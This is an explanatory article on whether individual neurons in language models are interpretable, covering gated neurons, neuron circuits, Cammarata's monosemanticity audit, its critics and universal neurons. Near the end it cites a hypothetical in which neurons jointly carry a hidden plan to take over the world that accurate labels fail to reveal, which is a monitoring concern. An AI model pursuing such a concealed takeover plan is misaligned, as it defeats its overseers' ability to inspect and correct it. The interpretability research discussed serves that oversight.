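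After applying the function, the layer multiplies the activations by a table of weights and adds the result to a running total, the residual stream, which all later layers use. No such function acts separately on each number in the residual stream, so its axes are not privileged in the same way. Bolukbasi and colleagues found BERT's "neurons" no more meaningful than random directions, but they studied the numbers in BERT's final vector rather than the activations inside its layers, so their result is only weak evidence about neurons in the stricter sense.

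### A gated neuron and its two poles

In many recent language models, each neuron compares the incoming vector *x* with two learned directions, a gate *g* and an input direction *u*. Its activation is

$$a=\text{SiLU}(g\cdot x)\,(u\cdot x),\qquad \text{SiLU}(z)=\frac{z}{1+e^{-z}}$$

and it adds *a* times a fixed output vector *w* to the residual stream. SiLU is close to *z* when *z* is large and positive, and close to zero when *z* is large and negative. The neuron therefore has a strong effect only when its gate is open, meaning that *g*·*x* is positive. If *g*·*x* is 2 and *u*·*x* is 3, the activation is about 5.3. If *u*·*x* is −3 instead, the activation is −5.3. With *g*·*x* at −4 and *u*·*x* at 3, the gate is nearly closed and the activation is only about −0.2.

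A neuron has two poles, positive and negative activation. At the negative pole, it adds a multiple of −*w*, so the two poles have opposite effects. Quite different texts may activate each pole. The choice of which pole to call positive is arbitrary, since reversing the signs of both *u* and *w* leaves the neuron's output unchanged. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) calls a neuron a "context-gated steering vector" because the context determines how much of the fixed vector *w* it adds.

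### Circuits as small as those of sparse autoencoders

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured how many neurons Llama 3.1 8B, a language model, needs for subject-verb agreement. (The lead author is not the Arora who proposed the atoms of discourse.) The model should give "are" a higher probability than "is" after "The parents", and the reverse after "The parent". Harder examples place another noun between the subject and the verb, as in "The secretaries near the cars".

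For each of four sentence types, they used 300 pairs of sentences to estimate how much each neuron affected the choice of verb. They kept the most influential neurons, called a circuit, and replaced the activations of all the others with their averages. They then tested the circuit on 40 new pairs. If *m* is the strength of the preference for the correct verb form, the circuit's faithfulness is

$$\frac{m(\text{circuit})-m(\text{nothing})}{m(\text{whole model})-m(\text{nothing})}$$

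where "nothing" means that every activation is replaced with its average. If *m* is 5 for the whole model, 1 for nothing and 4.6 for the circuit, the faithfulness is 0.9. In a second test, they averaged out only the circuit's own neurons, which should destroy the preference.

Earlier comparisons between neurons and sparse autoencoder (SAE) units used the vectors that a layer adds to the residual stream. Using the neurons' activations instead made the circuits about 100 times smaller. A better estimate of each neuron's influence closed the remaining gap with SAEs, and about 200 neurons then gave nearly perfect results on both tests.

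In another task, the model had to name the capital of the state that contains a given city. Small groups of neurons represented intermediate steps, such as identifying the city's state, and changing these neurons' activations changed the answer.

These results remove one reason to prefer SAEs, the claim that they describe a computation with fewer parts. Circuits made of neurons also avoid the uninterpretable error that SAEs leave because they reconstruct activations imperfectly. But a small circuit can still be hard to interpret, and most of this evidence concerns a single grammatical rule.

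### Cats, cars and V shapes

In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that most neurons have one main function. Cammarata works at the interpretability company Goodfire and had helped make the original case that networks store unrelated concepts in the same neurons. The best-known example was a neuron in InceptionV1, an image-recognition model from 2014, that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

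Cammarata now describes the neuron as a detector of V shapes. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, it also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, while rounded shapes push its activation in the opposite direction. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* adds that it responds to pool tables but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. These other cases matter because someone looking only at cats and cars could invent many features they share. According to HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, the essay was revised to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars, with the V shape as their common feature.

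Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with later improvements in network design, keeping its size and training data the same. The share of neurons in the last layer that were easy to interpret rose from almost none to 99–100%. If the neurons had been hard to interpret mainly because the network had too few of them, a better design should not have helped so much.

For most of the remaining cases, Cammarata proposes recursive generalization, in which a neuron starts with one pattern and gradually adds related ones. One neuron in a language model first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the trained neuron might think it combined unrelated things. *I Can See Everything* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes another example from the essay, a neuron that responded mainly to "pr" but also to some Bengali text and to web addresses written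 in base64. The Bengali corresponded to "pr", and the decoded addresses contained words with "pr".

In a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimated that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. A neuron with one job at its positive pole and an unrelated job at its negative pole counts as two poles with one job each, so the share of whole neurons with a single job could be lower.

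### Predicting a neuron from its description

On 10 November 2026, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, including Cammarata, reported more detailed tests from Goodfire in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a language model that uses only some of its neurons for each token.

Setting the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations to zero raised the model's average error in predicting text by only 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence came from activations above its 97th percentile or below its 3rd. This makes neurons easier to study, because a description can focus on the strongest activations. The result does not mean that 92% of the neurons could be removed, because different neurons activate weakly on different texts.

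They then examined what each neuron does in the network by tracing, for different texts, which earlier neurons activated it and which later neurons depended on its output. They grouped similar patterns into "modes", so two texts about different subjects belong to the same mode if the neuron does the same thing in both. Most neurons had only one mode, or one mode that accounted for nearly all of their effect. A neuron for Colorado, for example, also had a rare mode for tornadoes. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic. Like Bolukbasi and colleagues, they used random directions as a baseline.

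To test whether people could use these findings, they had AI agents experiment on neurons and write short descriptions. A language model that received only a description then had three tasks:

- It predicted whether the neuron would respond to a passage, with 95% accuracy when the alternative was random text.
- It predicted the neuron's strong activations token by token. Restoring these predicted values after switching the neuron off repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired.
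- It wrote texts that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The first task is fairly easy. The label "sport" is too broad for a tennis neuron, but it might be enough to tell that neuron's texts from random ones. The second task is much stricter, because predictions from a vague label would leave most of the damage unrepaired. It resembles the test on SAE units in which Paulo and Belrose got mostly negative results, but it covers only strong activations and the damage from a single neuron. Errors that are harmless for one neuron could add up if predicted values replaced the activations of thousands at once.

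### What a neuron adds

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic on 23 November, looked at what neurons contribute to the output as well as what activates them. They tested three common objections to studying individual neurons:

- One neuron may respond to many unrelated inputs.
- The directions that represent a concept may change between layers.
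- The model may spread a single fact over many neurons.

On the first objection, they found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B was active in a prompt about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and in another about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases, it made the word "John" more likely. An automatic description of the texts that activated the neuron didn't mention the name. The neuron's gate was open only when its activation was negative, so it produced "John" by adding a multiple of −*w*.

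The tool and the Gospel's author share only the name "John", just as the Bellcore titles c2 and m4 share the word "survey" but use it in different senses. Whether the neuron represents one concept depends on whether a name counts as a concept. The 1% figure refers to what a neuron contributes on a single occasion, so it would not include a neuron that contributed one concept in one text and an unrelated concept in another.

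To test the second objection, Shone and Dunlap moved neurons' outputs to other layers. The outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. All layers add to the same residual stream, so a direction can keep its role throughout the model, even though the architecture doesn't favour any particular axes in the stream.

The results partly confirmed the third objection. Making the model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. People can therefore interpret the individual neurons, although no single neuron stores the fact.

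In the second part of their work, Shone and Dunlap used neurons to detect harmful text. They chose the neurons using each one's description, the passages that activated it most and the words its output promoted. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples. The neurons could also be used to change the model's behaviour about as well as trained methods could. This is good evidence that the descriptions capture real effects, at least for neurons chosen to suit the task.

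### How broad is one job?

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks Cammarata's definition of a single meaning is too loose. According to IBTimes UK, several of the essay's examples still look polysemantic to him, and he called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability".

The objection has some force, because almost any two things have something in common. If "iy" and "do it yourself" count as one job, a chain of associations can explain many apparent mixtures. Cammarata accepts that the percentage depends on what counts as one thing and on how weak an activation one includes. For example, the strongest activations of a neuron for the *Titanic* concern the ship, while weaker ones include other voyages and steam engines. Cammarata replies that the exact percentage matters less than why things share a neuron,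 because knowing one of them gives a researcher a clue to the others only if they are related.

*Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* (2026) shows why the two sides can disagree about the same neuron. Researchers use at least five criteria for whether a neuron has a single meaning: a coherent set of inputs, reliable detection of one concept, a short description, a single causal role, and no smaller parts. A neuron can meet one criterion and fail another. The "John" neuron seems to have a single causal role, but its inputs, which include a password cracker and a Gospel, are not a coherent set. The neuron for V shapes has a short description, though it may not detect every V shape reliably.

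### From 1.7% to 90%

Mowshowitz points out that the 90% estimate is not comparable to the 1.7% of neurons found interpretable in a 2023 OpenAI project, also started by Cammarata. The two figures come from different models and measure different things. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* explains that the 2023 project found descriptions that accounted for more than half of the variation in activation for only 5,203 of about 307,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL. Cammarata's audit instead estimated how many poles have one main function.

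A neuron can respond strongly to only one concept and still fail the 2023 test. For example, a neuron might have an activation of 10 on every mention of the *Titanic* (one token in a thousand) and otherwise vary randomly around zero with a standard deviation of 1. The label "*Titanic*" would correctly describe all of its strongest activations but account for only about 9% of the variance, because the small fluctuations occur on nearly every token.

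Hindustan Times reports a newer audit of GPT-2 XL in which Cammarata, using modern AI tools, estimates that about 70% of 500 randomly chosen neurons have one main meaning. The earlier figure for the same network was 1.7%. The increase must come from better tools, a different standard or both, but the figures do not show how much each contributed.

### What a partial description misses

Nanda also worries that a researcher can understand part of what a neuron does without being able to guarantee that they understand all of it. Hindustan Times gives the example of a neuron for pointed objects that might contribute to a plan to take over the world when it is active together with a neuron for socks. The two labels could be accurate without revealing the plan.

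The experiments of Tigges and colleagues partly address this worry by showing that weak activations have little effect on average. However, a small average rise in error over ordinary text doesn't rule out a large effect in a rare case. Their circuit tracing is more relevant because it shows which neurons act together, but only for the texts that someone has examined.

Other critics doubt that readable neurons bring researchers much closer to understanding a whole model. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), Chris Potts of Stanford University called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of the internal computation in the best models. Even if every neuron had a clear label, researchers would still have to work out how millions of them combine.

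### Completeness and the number of neurons

A layer's output is exactly the sum of its neurons' output vectors, each multiplied by that neuron's activation, plus a constant in some models. The neurons are therefore complete for that layer, but not for the whole model, because attention, the part of a language model that moves information between tokens, also adds vectors to the residual stream.

*Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* (2025) compared neurons with principal components in AlexNet, an early image-recognition model. Explanations based on principal components were more complete and easier to interpret, because the components captured information spread over many neurons. This is evidence against treating neurons as the best units in every network. But AlexNet is older than InceptionV1, whose neurons became much more readable after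 changes to its design, so the result may not apply to newer models.

How finely individual neurons divide concepts depends partly on how many neurons the network has. Cammarata trained versions of the improved InceptionV1 that differed in size by a factor of 300. In a small version, one neuron might respond to many kinds of car, while a large one had separate neurons for specific kinds. One can therefore read "car" from a single neuron in the small network but might need to combine several in the large one. Feature splitting in SAEs follows the same pattern. Neither network shows which division of concepts is the basic one.

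There is also no good reason to expect a network's neurons to be a minimal set of concepts. Training optimizes the network for accurate predictions, and several neurons with overlapping functions may improve them. Shone and Dunlap found that many related neurons contribute to one fact, which suggests some redundancy of this kind.

### Neurons in a retrained network

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, tested whether the same neurons appear in different networks. They compared five versions of GPT-2 that had the same design and training data but different random starting values. For each neuron in one version, they found the neuron in each other version whose activations correlated most with its own over 100 million tokens. As a baseline, they repeated the search after randomly rotating the neurons in the other version, and subtracted the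 second correlation from the first. They called a neuron universal if this difference averaged more than 0.5 over the four other versions.

Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in GPT-2 Medium (about 1.3%) counted as universal, compared with 4.16% in GPT-2 Small. The universal neurons usually had clear meanings. Some responded to a particular letter, one to medical texts, and one to tokens just after a comma. Another made the model less likely to write a number between 1700 and 2050, which would usually be a year.

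In *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025) followed five versions of GPT-2 Small during training. The share of universal neurons rose from 4.74% after 100,000 training steps to 5.71% after 300,000, and more than 80% of the neurons universal at one stage were still universal at the next. The share depends heavily on the threshold. At 300,000 steps, it was 11.33% with a required difference of 0.4 and 2.41% with 0.6.

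Setting all the universal neurons to zero changed the model's predictions substantially, while setting all the others to zero changed them very little, even though the others outnumber the universal neurons by about 16 to 1. Much of the effect came from the first layer, where it was far larger than in deeper layers. If the result also holds for other models, the neurons that reappear after retraining may be a small but important part of a network.

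These tests look for a single matching neuron, so they miss cases in which one network divides a job among several neurons. They also used small models of an old design, and neurons in newer models may match more often. Still, the contrast with the fixed axes of a single network is large. The nonlinear function fixes each network's axes, but the random starting values can affect which concepts those axes represent. Gurnee and colleagues cite earlier work, mostly on image models, in which retrained networks learned the same low-dimensional subspaces but not the same axes within them.
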